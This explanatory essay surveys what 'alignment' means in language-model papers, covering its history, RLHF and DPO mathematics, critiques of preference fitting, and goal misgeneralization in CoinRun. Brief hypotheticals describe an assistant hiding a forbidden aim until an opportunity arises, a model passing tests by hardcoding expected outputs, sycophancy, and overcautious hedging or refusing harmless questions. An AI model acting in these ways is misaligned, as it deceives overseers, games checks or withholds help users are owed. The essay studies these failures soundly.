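# What "alignment" means in language-model survey papers, and the older technical senses of the word

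## What a definition of alignment has to specify

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment usually means agreement between an AI system and what people want from it. Researchers use the word for this property, for the work of giving it to a system, and for the field that studies the problem. Much of the recent literature concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants.

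Survey papers do not share one definition of alignment. In the early survey *Large Language Model Alignment*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) found no consensus on key concepts and terms. Writers often used "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably. Shen, Jin and colleagues also warned that readers could confuse "alignment" on its own with bilingual alignment, a much older term from machine translation.

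### The relation and its four questions

In everyday speech, people align one thing with another, such as a shelf with the edge of a window. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper about the competing uses of "AI alignment", likewise start from the observation that alignment is a binary relation. To call x aligned with y is to claim that the two agree or are congruous. A definition of AI alignment therefore has to specify both x and y, and Jha and colleagues sort existing usage into three ideals according to what x and y are taken to be.

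In the phrase "x is aligned with y", x could be the text a model produces, the goal it pursues (if it has one), the objective its developers wrote down, or the whole system of product, company and users. Candidates for y include a user's request, a developer's intention, a set of recorded preferences and the values of a society. Suppose a bank instructs its chat assistant to steer customers towards the most expensive loan, and the assistant does so. The assistant is aligned with the bank's instructions but not with the customers' interests. One person could therefore call it aligned and another call it misaligned, even if they agree about everything it did.

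A definition also has to specify how to measure agreement between x and y. Suppose x is a model's answers and y is what users prefer. One researcher might count how often paid raters choose the model's answers over another model's, and another might ask users a month later whether the answers helped. A model that flatters people could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Finally, a definition has to specify what counts as failure, including whether one bad answer in a thousand makes a model misaligned and whether an honest mistake is a failure of alignment or only of competence. Jha and colleagues formulate one definition under which a system is misaligned if its outputs fall short of the most competent ones in any respect. Few people who speak of "aligned models" can have such a demanding standard in mind.

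### Correspondence, conformity and two kinds of ambiguity

The technical uses of "alignment" fall into two families. In the correspondence sense, to align is to pair up the elements of two sets. For example, a word alignment between the English phrase "the white house" and the French "la maison blanche" links "the" to "la", "white" to "blanche" and "house" to "maison", without changing either phrase. Here x and y are the words of the two phrases, and the relation between linked words is translation. A researcher can measure success by comparing the links with those a bilingual person would draw, and failure is a wrong or missing link.

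In the conformity sense, one side is a standard that the other has to meet. If a chat model refuses a harmless question, its developers change the model, not the user. The ordinary word "alignment" doesn't specify which side has to change. In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, complained that "value alignment" can suggest that humans and machines each have values and must bring them together. Some researchers do propose a "bidirectional" alignment of this kind, but most definitions treat the human side as fixed.

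These families give rise to two kinds of ambiguity. A homonym is a word form with separate technical meanings, such as "alignment" in translation and "alignment" with human values. A specialist in one does not need to know anything about the other. Both uses arguably descend from the idea of putting things in line, so "homonym" here describes only how the fields use the word now. In polysemy, the milder case, one word has several related meanings within one subject. An example is the call for papers for an AI alignment track at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which the linguist Mark Liberman reproduced in Language Log's *Alignment*. It opens with the aim that the goals and actions of AI systems be aligned with human values, then lists eight topics under the same heading, including security against malicious users, the interpretability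 of models and government policy. A researcher could work on any of these without asking whose values a system follows.

Liberman also searched a scholarly index for the word "alignment" on its own and found about 19,000 results for 1970–1974 and 1.22 million for 2010–2014. These counts are rough, and the index grew over the period, but nearly all of the rise came before AI researchers took up the term, when scientists were already using it heavily for other things.

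### How developers make a chat model

Definitions of alignment for language models usually assume some knowledge of how developers build them. In the first stage, pretraining, developers take a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast collection of text. They repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues a text the way similar texts tend to go on. If a user types a question about the capital of Australia, the base model may answer it or add a second quiz question, because web pages often print such questions in lists. Shen and colleagues say alignment is needed because next-word prediction is not necessarily in line with human values.

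Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions. People, or now often other models, write good answers to a range of requests, and the developers continue training the model on these examples, still by having it predict the text. The model learns to respond to questions by answering them.

Training on comparisons usually follows. The model produces two or more answers to one request, and a person or another AI model marks the best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a judge would favour. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Other methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Companies mix and repeat these steps in different ways, and many now add training on mathematics or programming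 tasks where software can check the result.

Many papers call the comparison stage of training "alignment", and some include the instruction stage as well. In this usage, the word refers to a training step, whether or not the resulting system agrees with what people want. That agreement depends on who made the comparisons and what they were asked to judge.

### Where the term came from

This worry predates the use of "alignment" to describe it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article by the founder of cybernetics, describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He wrote that when a machine acts too fast for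 people to intervene, they need to be sure that it contains "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Here x is the purpose that people put into the machine, and y is the purpose they have. Wiener did not call the match between them alignment, but a later essay on the website OpenMind introduces the passage as an illustration of "a failure of value alignment".

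Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. He was contributing to a written discussion on the website Edge, though Shen and colleagues describe the source as an interview. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, reproduced much of his contribution. Russell assumed a machine that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes specified by its designer. If the score depends on only k of the n variables in a situation, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower the score, and one of them may be something people care about. In Wiener's factory, the score would count the bottles made but ignore how many went unsold. Russell concluded that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He thought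 the problem would need to be solved even for relatively unintelligent systems.

Russell was not the first to use the phrase "value alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, traces it to a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which attracted few citations and may or may not have influenced him. It is also uncertain who proposed "alignment" as the name for the whole problem, because two participants' recollections in that discussion conflict. The contributor from MIRI recalled that Russell suggested the name to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Another participant reported that Russell, when asked at an event, denied coining it.

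MIRI's drafts give firmer dates. According to its contributor, they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had "aligned AI" by 20 November. The institute left out "value" so that readers would not think the whole subject was teaching a machine what to value. The resulting *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* uses "aligned" without saying with what, though a footnote already suggests "a more careful wording" about whose interests the system should serve.

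Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a talk at Stanford on 5 May 2016 with the phrase in its title. In the abstract of *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky asks whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. Because the task is so modest, the difficulty must lie in making a powerful agent pursue any target safely. The name spread over the next few years. The LessWrong chronology lists a newsletter under that name in April 2018 and the Alignment Forum, for research, in July.

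*Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 paper by DeepMind researchers, applied the word to language systems, but the word became common in language-model papers from 2022. That year Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that they trained through the stages described above. They wrote that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded, in a sentence that Jha and colleagues quote, that "these models are not aligned with their users". In this usage x was the output of a product and y was what its users wanted, whereas Russell's x was the objective of a highly capable decision-maker and his y was the values of the human race.

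### The definitions of Christiano and Gabriel

Surveys often cite a definition from *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, a 2018 post by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. An AI system A is aligned with a person H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano meant this as a statement about motive, so an AI system that misunderstands a request or lacks some fact about the world can still be aligned, just as a human assistant in the same position may still be trying to help.

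Shen and colleagues, by contrast, describe AI alignment as ensuring that systems "produce outputs that are in line with human values". A system can easily meet one definition and fail the other. A medical assistant that is trying to help but recommends the wrong dose is aligned by Christiano's definition, though its output fails Shen and colleagues'. An assistant that gives excellent advice for years because it is waiting for an opportunity to do something its owners would forbid has so far produced outputs that meet Shen and colleagues' definition, but its motive fails Christiano's.

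Shen and colleagues object that Christiano's definition is too general, since almost all AI models try to do what their creators want. This seems to assume the point at issue, because Christiano was concerned that training might produce a system with some other aim. Such a system would not meet his definition, however carefully its creators had worked. The more serious difficulty is measurement, since nobody can tell from a model's answers what it is trying to do. It is also doubtful that a simple program tries to do anything.

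Christiano did not distinguish between the different things "what H wants" could mean. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, separated instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. If a student gives a system an essay and types "cut this to 500 words", a system that follows only the instruction could keep the first 500 words and delete the rest, while one that follows her intention would shorten the essay and preserve its argument.

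Gabriel distinguishes revealed preferences from ideal ones. A student's revealed preferences are those her conduct shows; for example, she might always accept whichever version flatters her prose. Her ideal preferences are those she would have if she were rational and well informed, for example if she knew that the examiner deducts marks for missing references. Her interests are what is in fact good for her, which might be learning to edit for herself. Values concern what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, and could include a college rule against outside help.

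Each target has a weakness. A system that obeys instructions literally can fail like Wiener's bottle factory, and a person can intend or prefer something that harms others. Gabriel favoured values, which raises the question of whose values, since people hold different moral beliefs even after discussion. He thought researchers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that they didn't have to discover the true morality first.

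The comparisons that developers collect in training are closest to revealed preferences, because they record which answer a particular judge chose on a particular occasion. Drawing conclusions about "human values" from these choices requires an argument that the judges chose well and that their choices can represent other people's.

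## Alignment as fitting human preferences

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) needed a measurable definition of alignment to show that InstructGPT was better aligned with its users than its predecessor, GPT-3. They wrote that the definition of alignment "has historically been a vague and confusing topic", and their paper uses several definitions.

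The stated aim of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is a model that acts in accordance with the user's intentions, both explicit, such as an instruction to summarise a text, and implicit, such as the wish not to be misled. For practical purposes, the paper adopts a formula from Askell and colleagues, by which an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless. Its main measurement, however, is how often paid contractors ("labelers") preferred one model's answers to another's. The paper also calls next-word prediction a "misaligned" objective, because it differs from the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely. This use of the word applies to the training objective rather than the model's output, and is close to what some surveys call outer alignment.

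The researchers could only approximate what they intended to measure. The labelers had not written the requests, so they had to guess what the user meant. Judging honesty would have required comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, which the researchers could not read, so they measured whether the statements were true. They first asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this took too much speculation about how people would use the text, so they asked instead about narrower signs of harm, such as sexual or violent content. They also put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

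Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not to any broader notion of human values. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. The requests came mostly from OpenAI customers. For most of the project, the company chose these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

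Even within this one paper, the descriptions can conflict. When users told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It followed the instruction more closely but was less harmless.

### Definitions in surveys and textbooks

Later research papers often use the same measurement but don't specify whose preferences it records. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), a paper on training with shortened answers, describes the problem as "aligning the outputs of large language models with human preferences". *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) presents a way to choose which comparisons to train on and describes the result as better "model alignment". Both papers treat alignment as fitting a language model or its output to human preferences in general. In practice, the model is fitted to a file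 of comparisons made by particular people or programs.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) mentions the word's older meaning, then defines alignment as "the process of aligning model outputs with human expectations". The definition repeats the word it is meant to explain, but it specifies the two things being aligned. Xiao and Zhu add that an output may not match the goals or contexts that users intended, and that the ultimate purpose of alignment is a helpful and safe model.

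*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) defines alignment as "ensuring that models are helpful, honest, and harmless", a formula from Askell and colleagues. It then divides the methods into those that train a reward model on preference data and those that use the preferences directly. Both kinds learn from preferences, so to connect them to the definition, a reader has to assume that judges prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers.

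In the mathematical review *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) describes alignment training as "an iterative process of post-training refinement" that turns a raw pretrained model into a helpful assistant. In this usage, a model counts as aligned once it has gone through that process.

Other texts say little about the goal of alignment and introduce the term mainly through a list of methods. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text, treats preference-based alignment as "a family of distinct methods" and asks students to distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes RLHF, DPO and several variants of DPO as part of an "alignment phase". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that DPO trains a model "to satisfy human preferences", and *A Technical Survey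 of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that it optimises the model "to align with human preferences".

These definitions can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a user believes that a herbal tea cures diabetes and asks a chat assistant to confirm it, expecting a yes. If the relevant "human expectations" are this user's, an assistant that agrees is aligned by Xiao and Zhu's definition, although they would presumably reply that safe outputs are part of the goal. The assistant is not aligned by the definition in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, because its answer is neither honest nor harmless. If alignment means fitting preferences, the result depends on whether the judges were people like this user or people with medical knowledge who were told to check facts.

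If alignment is a process, a model that agrees with the user about the tea could have completed it. Krishnamurthy describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its users, as a known artefact of alignment training. This makes sense only if "alignment" is the name of a procedure. If the word meant agreement with what is good for users, alignment training would be making the model less aligned.

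### Instruction alignment and preference alignment

Xiao and Zhu separate two kinds of alignment that other authors often treat as one. They call fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers *instruction alignment*. The procedure is almost the same as pretraining, except that only the words of the answer count towards the model's error.

*Human preference alignment* uses judgements of which answer is better. Xiao and Zhu justify this extra step by saying that people often struggle to explain what makes an answer ethically correct or culturally appropriate, so nobody can write enough examples to define it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the more practical reason that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. For example, someone who could not write a good sonnet may still be able to choose the better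 of two.

These two kinds of alignment use different human standards. In instruction alignment, y is a set of exemplary answers, and a trained model fails to the extent that it assigns them low probability. Such training contains no information about which of two bad answers is worse. In preference alignment, y is a set of choices between pairs of answers, neither of which has to be good. A model could learn from a thousand comparisons between mediocre summaries, even if the training data contained no excellent ones.

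Xiao and Zhu also count prompting, or choosing the text that a user or developer gives the model, as a form of alignment that needs no training. This widens what is being aligned from the trained model to the model together with its prompt. A company could then align or misalign the same model by editing a paragraph of instructions. That is reasonable for a finished product, but it makes "this model is aligned" incomplete unless the speaker also gives the prompt.

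### The mathematics of preference fitting

Nearly all of the preference methods start from the same assumption about how people choose. Suppose a judge sees a request q and two answers, A and B, and picks one. (Most papers write x for the request and y for the answer, which would clash with the two sides of the alignment relation.) The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical score, its reward r. The probability that the judge prefers A is

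P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(q, A)) / [exp(r(q, A)) + exp(r(q, B))] = σ(r(q, A) − r(q, B))

Here r(q, A) is the reward of answer A to request q, and exp is the exponential function. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number z into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. If judges prefer A with probability p, A's reward minus the other answer's is ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

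Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them by training the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −ln σ(r(q, preferred answer) − r(q, rejected answer)). For each request, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

In the second step of RLHF, developers train the language model to do well on this reward. They look for the model π that achieves

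maximum of E[r(q, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the language model being trained, and π(a | q) is the probability that it gives answer a to request q. E[r(q, a)] is the average reward over the requests in the training set and the answers that π gives to them. The reference model π₀ is usually the model after instruction training. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)] over the answers that π gives. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as π moves away from π₀. The positive number β weights this penalty.

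Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its answers. A language model that moves far from the reference can produce strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

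This objective has an exact solution, which researchers call the optimal policy:

π(a | q) = π₀(a | q) · exp(r(q, a) / β) / Z(q)

The trained model starts from the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(q) is the sum of π₀(a | q) · exp(r(q, a) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can calculate Z(q), because there are far too many possible answers, so RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error. (One formula in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing by it. This would reverse the effect of β, and it does not fit the survey's own formula for DPO's implicit reward.)

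DPO avoids the trial and error by turning the solution round. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward:

r(q, a) = β · ln[π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)] + β · ln Z(q)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and Z(q) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. For each record in which a judge preferred A to B, the DPO loss is

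−ln σ( β · ln[π(A | q) / π₀(A | q)] − β · ln[π(B | q) / π₀(B | q)] )

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the records. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The model learns most from pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order. The ratio of π to π₀ takes the place of a separate reward model.

### Which of the resulting models is aligned?

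Suppose annotators compare two answers to one request and prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the reference model gives each answer with probability 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between A and B is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by exp(ln 4 / β), or 4 raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, the odds become 4 to 1 and the model gives A with probability 0.80. If β is 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1, and if β is 0.1, they are more than a million to one.

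Developers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the trained model's answer to a baseline's. The table gives the win rate against the reference model, with identical answers counting as half a win.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of answer A | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 63% |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 65% |

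All four models fit the same preferences, and each is the exact solution for its own β. A researcher who equates alignment with the win rate would choose the last model, which almost never gives an answer that annotators preferred in one comparison out of five. A researcher who thinks a model should reflect people's preferences in proportion would choose β = 1. Someone who worries about errors in the reward model might choose β = 2.

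The best choice depends on why annotators sometimes preferred B. If A states the correct dose of a medicine and B a wrong one, those choices were mistakes and the model should always give A. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but that its developers don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. If instead A is a brief explanation and B a detailed one, the minority may be people who learn better from detail, and a model that always gives A never serves them. The comparison data can be identical in the two cases. The Bradley–Terry model has a single reward for each answer, so it treats a lasting difference between people like a mistake.

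Annotators normally disagree about as often as they would in an 80–20 split, where two people drawn at random would agree 68% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and because of cost they had only one person judge most of the comparisons. They acknowledged that aligning a model to the average labeler may be undesirable where people disagree, for example if a text mainly affects a minority group.

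At β = 1 the model's 0.80 equals the annotators' 80% only because the reference model was neutral. If the reference model gave A with probability 0.1, the same training with β = 1 would raise that probability to about 0.31. The model would be optimal by the RLHF objective but would still give the less popular answer more than two times in three. A model's behavior after preference training therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on human preferences.

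### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks that software can check, so it needs no reward model or human comparisons. Krishnamurthy illustrates it with nanochat, a small open-source project. The model writes several solutions to a school mathematics problem, and a program extracts the final number from each and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers.

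Authors disagree about whether RLVR is alignment. Krishnamurthy puts it under "alignment training", alongside RLHF and DPO, and argues that most modern alignment methods maximise a reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. On this view, the methods differ only in where the reward comes from and how developers optimise it. His introduction, however, describes alignment training as fine-tuning on human feedback, which RLVR does not use. The nanochat example also fits his formula poorly because it omits the penalty.

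Xiao and Zhu cover training for reasoning in a separate chapter from alignment. Their alignment chapter covers instructions and human preferences. But they also divide a model's development roughly into a pretraining stage and an alignment stage. Taken literally, that division would put everything after pretraining, including training for reasoning, under alignment.

If alignment means fitting human preferences, RLVR is not alignment, because the answer to a sum is correct whether or not anyone prefers it. RLVR arguably counts if alignment means doing what the user intends, since a user who asks for a sum wants the right answer. But then every gain in competence is also a gain in alignment, and Christiano's distinction between trying to help and succeeding disappears. If a company announced that alignment training had raised its model's score on a mathematics test, the wording would fit Krishnamurthy's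 classification, but a reader who takes "alignment" to concern values could easily misunderstand it.

In RLVR, agreement with human wishes still depends on whether the check captures what people want. A programmer who wants working code may supply ten tests. A model could pass them all, and receive the full reward, by returning the expected results for just those ten inputs. Krishnamurthy recommends RLVR as a way to prevent models from exploiting the quirks of a reward model. An exact check does remove that opportunity, but it may not cover everything the programmer wanted.

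### The case for a measurable definition

Researchers can test whether a model fits human preferences, which is an advantage over more ambitious definitions of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The labelers also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers could obtain these results without settling what human values are or what the model was trying to do.

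The researchers also hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did. In another test, they divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices about 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the labelers they were trained on. InstructGPT had evidently learned something more general than the tastes of individual contractors, though the second group of labelers came from the same suppliers as the first.

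A number also lets researchers compare methods and their drawbacks. Ouyang and colleagues calculated that the two main training steps for their largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. They could also measure, and then reduce, the model's loss of performance on other tasks, which they called an "alignment tax". Because DPO and RLHF share one objective, Rafailov and colleagues could test them against each other. They reported that DPO did at least as well on sentiment control, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

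Comparisons of win rates are less reliable between papers than within one, because a win rate depends on the judges, the requests and the rival model. InstructGPT's 85% fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of instruction-following at the start of its prompt. A laboratory using different judges and a different baseline could report 60% for a better model. Results from different papers are most comparable when researchers share a fixed set of requests and one group of judges.

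A precise measurement can also measure the wrong thing. *Natural Language Processing* lists the absence of ground truth among the main problems of RLHF, since developers can assess its quality only through proxy metrics. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, told labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect that this taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and mentioned the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. If they are right about the cause of the hedging, the training fitted the recorded preferences successfully but made the model worse.

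### Preferences as a stand-in for values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and satisfying them as the goal of alignment. It names RLHF and DPO as examples, because both assume that a reward function can represent what people prefer.

Tan and colleagues first argue that preference is a thin concept. Mathematically it is only an ordering of two options, and it can record a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement. It contains no reasons. An annotator who prefers a doctor's blunt letter to a gentle one may value honesty, or she may only like short letters. A reward model has to generalise from her choice to letters she has never seen, and these two explanations lead to opposite predictions about a long, honest letter.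 Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty, so a system that learns only the preferences is likely to go wrong in new situations. More comparisons can narrow down the explanations, but only if someone thinks to include long, honest letters.

The second argument is that a single numerical reward treats all values as commensurable, meaning that people can always trade one off against another on a common scale. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, yet not think them equally good. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this. If she has to choose and picks each option half the time, the model assigns them equal rewards, as it would if she were indifferent.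 The difference matters in practice because a small payment would settle the choice for someone who is indifferent, but might not for someone who is torn.

They also question the assumption that people's errors are random. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a standard model in which people usually choose the better option and deviate from it at random. Psychologists have found that human errors are often systematic. For instance, people respond to how a question is framed and dislike losses more than they value equal gains. A reward model that treats such choices as evidence of what people want will learn the errors along with the values. Finally, preferences change over time and depend on social norms, and some are morally unacceptable, so satisfying them may not be a proper goal.

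Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than fit human preferences. They also propose that the people affected should negotiate those standards. In the alignment relation, they keep x and replace y.

The best reply to Tan and colleagues starts from their own concession that learning a reward can be appropriate in narrow contexts, such as shopping for groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people are willing to weigh cost against quality or correctness against length. They add that developers mostly use RLHF in such settings, to judge things like how well a response follows its instructions. Their objection therefore applies much less to the method than to the claim that a model fitted to preferences is aligned with human values. Ouyang and colleagues expressly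 declined to make that claim.

A defender can also point out that a comparison can record more than a bare preference. When researchers tell labelers to put truthfulness first, the labelers apply the concept of truthfulness, and their choices reflect some of what it means. Developers could do the same for Tan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant by asking labelers which of two answers a good assistant would give. Somebody has to judge whether a system meets a standard, and Tan and colleagues themselves accept that people will ultimately have to test formal theories of moral reasoning against human judgements.

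This is a good defence of comparisons as evidence, but it means that preferences no longer define alignment, because y is now the standard the labelers were applying and their choices are only a means of measuring it. A paper that defends its method this way should specify the standard, and "human preferences" does not specify one. The defence is weakest for an assistant that manages someone's affairs over several years, because judgements of single answers contain little information about how to weigh her career against her health, or what to do when she changes her mind about both.

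## Broader definitions in survey papers

Some surveys define alignment more broadly to try to cover gaps left by recorded preferences. Those preferences describe how a model behaved while someone was judging it, but they give little evidence of what it will do in situations nobody included or why it gave the answers it did.

In *Large Language Model Alignment*, Tianhao Shen and colleagues complain that earlier reviews dealt mostly with outer alignment, which is whether the training objective that designers specify matches what they want. They define alignment as ensuring that "both the outer and inner objectives of AI agents align with human values". Designers define the outer objectives, while the inner ones are those "optimized within AI agents". In the alignment relation, x is now a pair of objectives, and both must agree with y.

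Their own survey is also uneven, with about eleven pages on outer alignment and four on inner alignment. They explain that many ideas about inner alignment were still theoretical in 2023, and some were only thought experiments.

### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment is difficult because a training objective has to be a number that a computer can calculate, whereas people mostly express their values in words. Tianhao Shen and colleagues add that values have many dimensions and differ between cultures, so designers have to decide which to include. The number also tends to become a worse guide to those values once a system is trained to maximise it, an effect known in economics as Goodhart's law.

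Comparisons between outputs can produce a wrong objective even if the judges make no mistakes. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), another long survey, gives the example of an action A that is always worth 1 and an action B that is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. A judge who compares the results will prefer A 60% of the time, so a reward model trained on those choices will give A the higher score. But B is worth 4 on average, so if the designers care about the average, they have specified the wrong objective.

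Inner alignment fails when the objective is right but training produces a system that pursues a different one. It isn't obvious what it means for a neural network to pursue an objective. The standard illustration is a video game.

### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of points and is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

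The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in training, moving right earned the same reward as getting the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

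To say when a system has a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its route τ through an environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

The first line gives the probability of the route if an agent that pursues a reward produced it. p(τ | R) is the probability of the route for an agent that pursues R, and η(R) is how plausible R was as a goal beforehand. The second line gives the probability of the route if it came from a "device", a rule for acting that nobody has optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average greater than p_device. By Bayes' rule, the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R), so the goal that best explains the route is the one for which this product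 is largest.

This partly answers the objection that nobody can tell what a model is trying to do. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities explicitly only for a small grid-based environment. For CoinRun, they proposed "move right" as a likely goal and tested it against the possibility that the agent was heading for a tall wall. The tests favoured "move right".

Raw scores are a poor guide to whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because a coin in a random place is often on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, reports that a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

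The failure was easy to reduce by changing the training levels, without changing the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably if it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the experiment, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

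### Criticisms of the division

That remedy makes it less clear that CoinRun is a failure of inner alignment. If the designers' specification is only the reward, they specified the right objective and the agent learned a different one. If the specification also includes the training levels, it was ambiguous, because it gave the agent no way to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Ji and colleagues list the choice of training environment among the ways designers can misspecify a task, yet they treat CoinRun as goal misgeneralization.

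Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the ambiguity more clearly. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, it went for the gem 89% of the time. They say this is goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. The same behaviour would have been a success if the designers had wanted yellow things, and nothing in the reward or the mazes distinguished the two goals.

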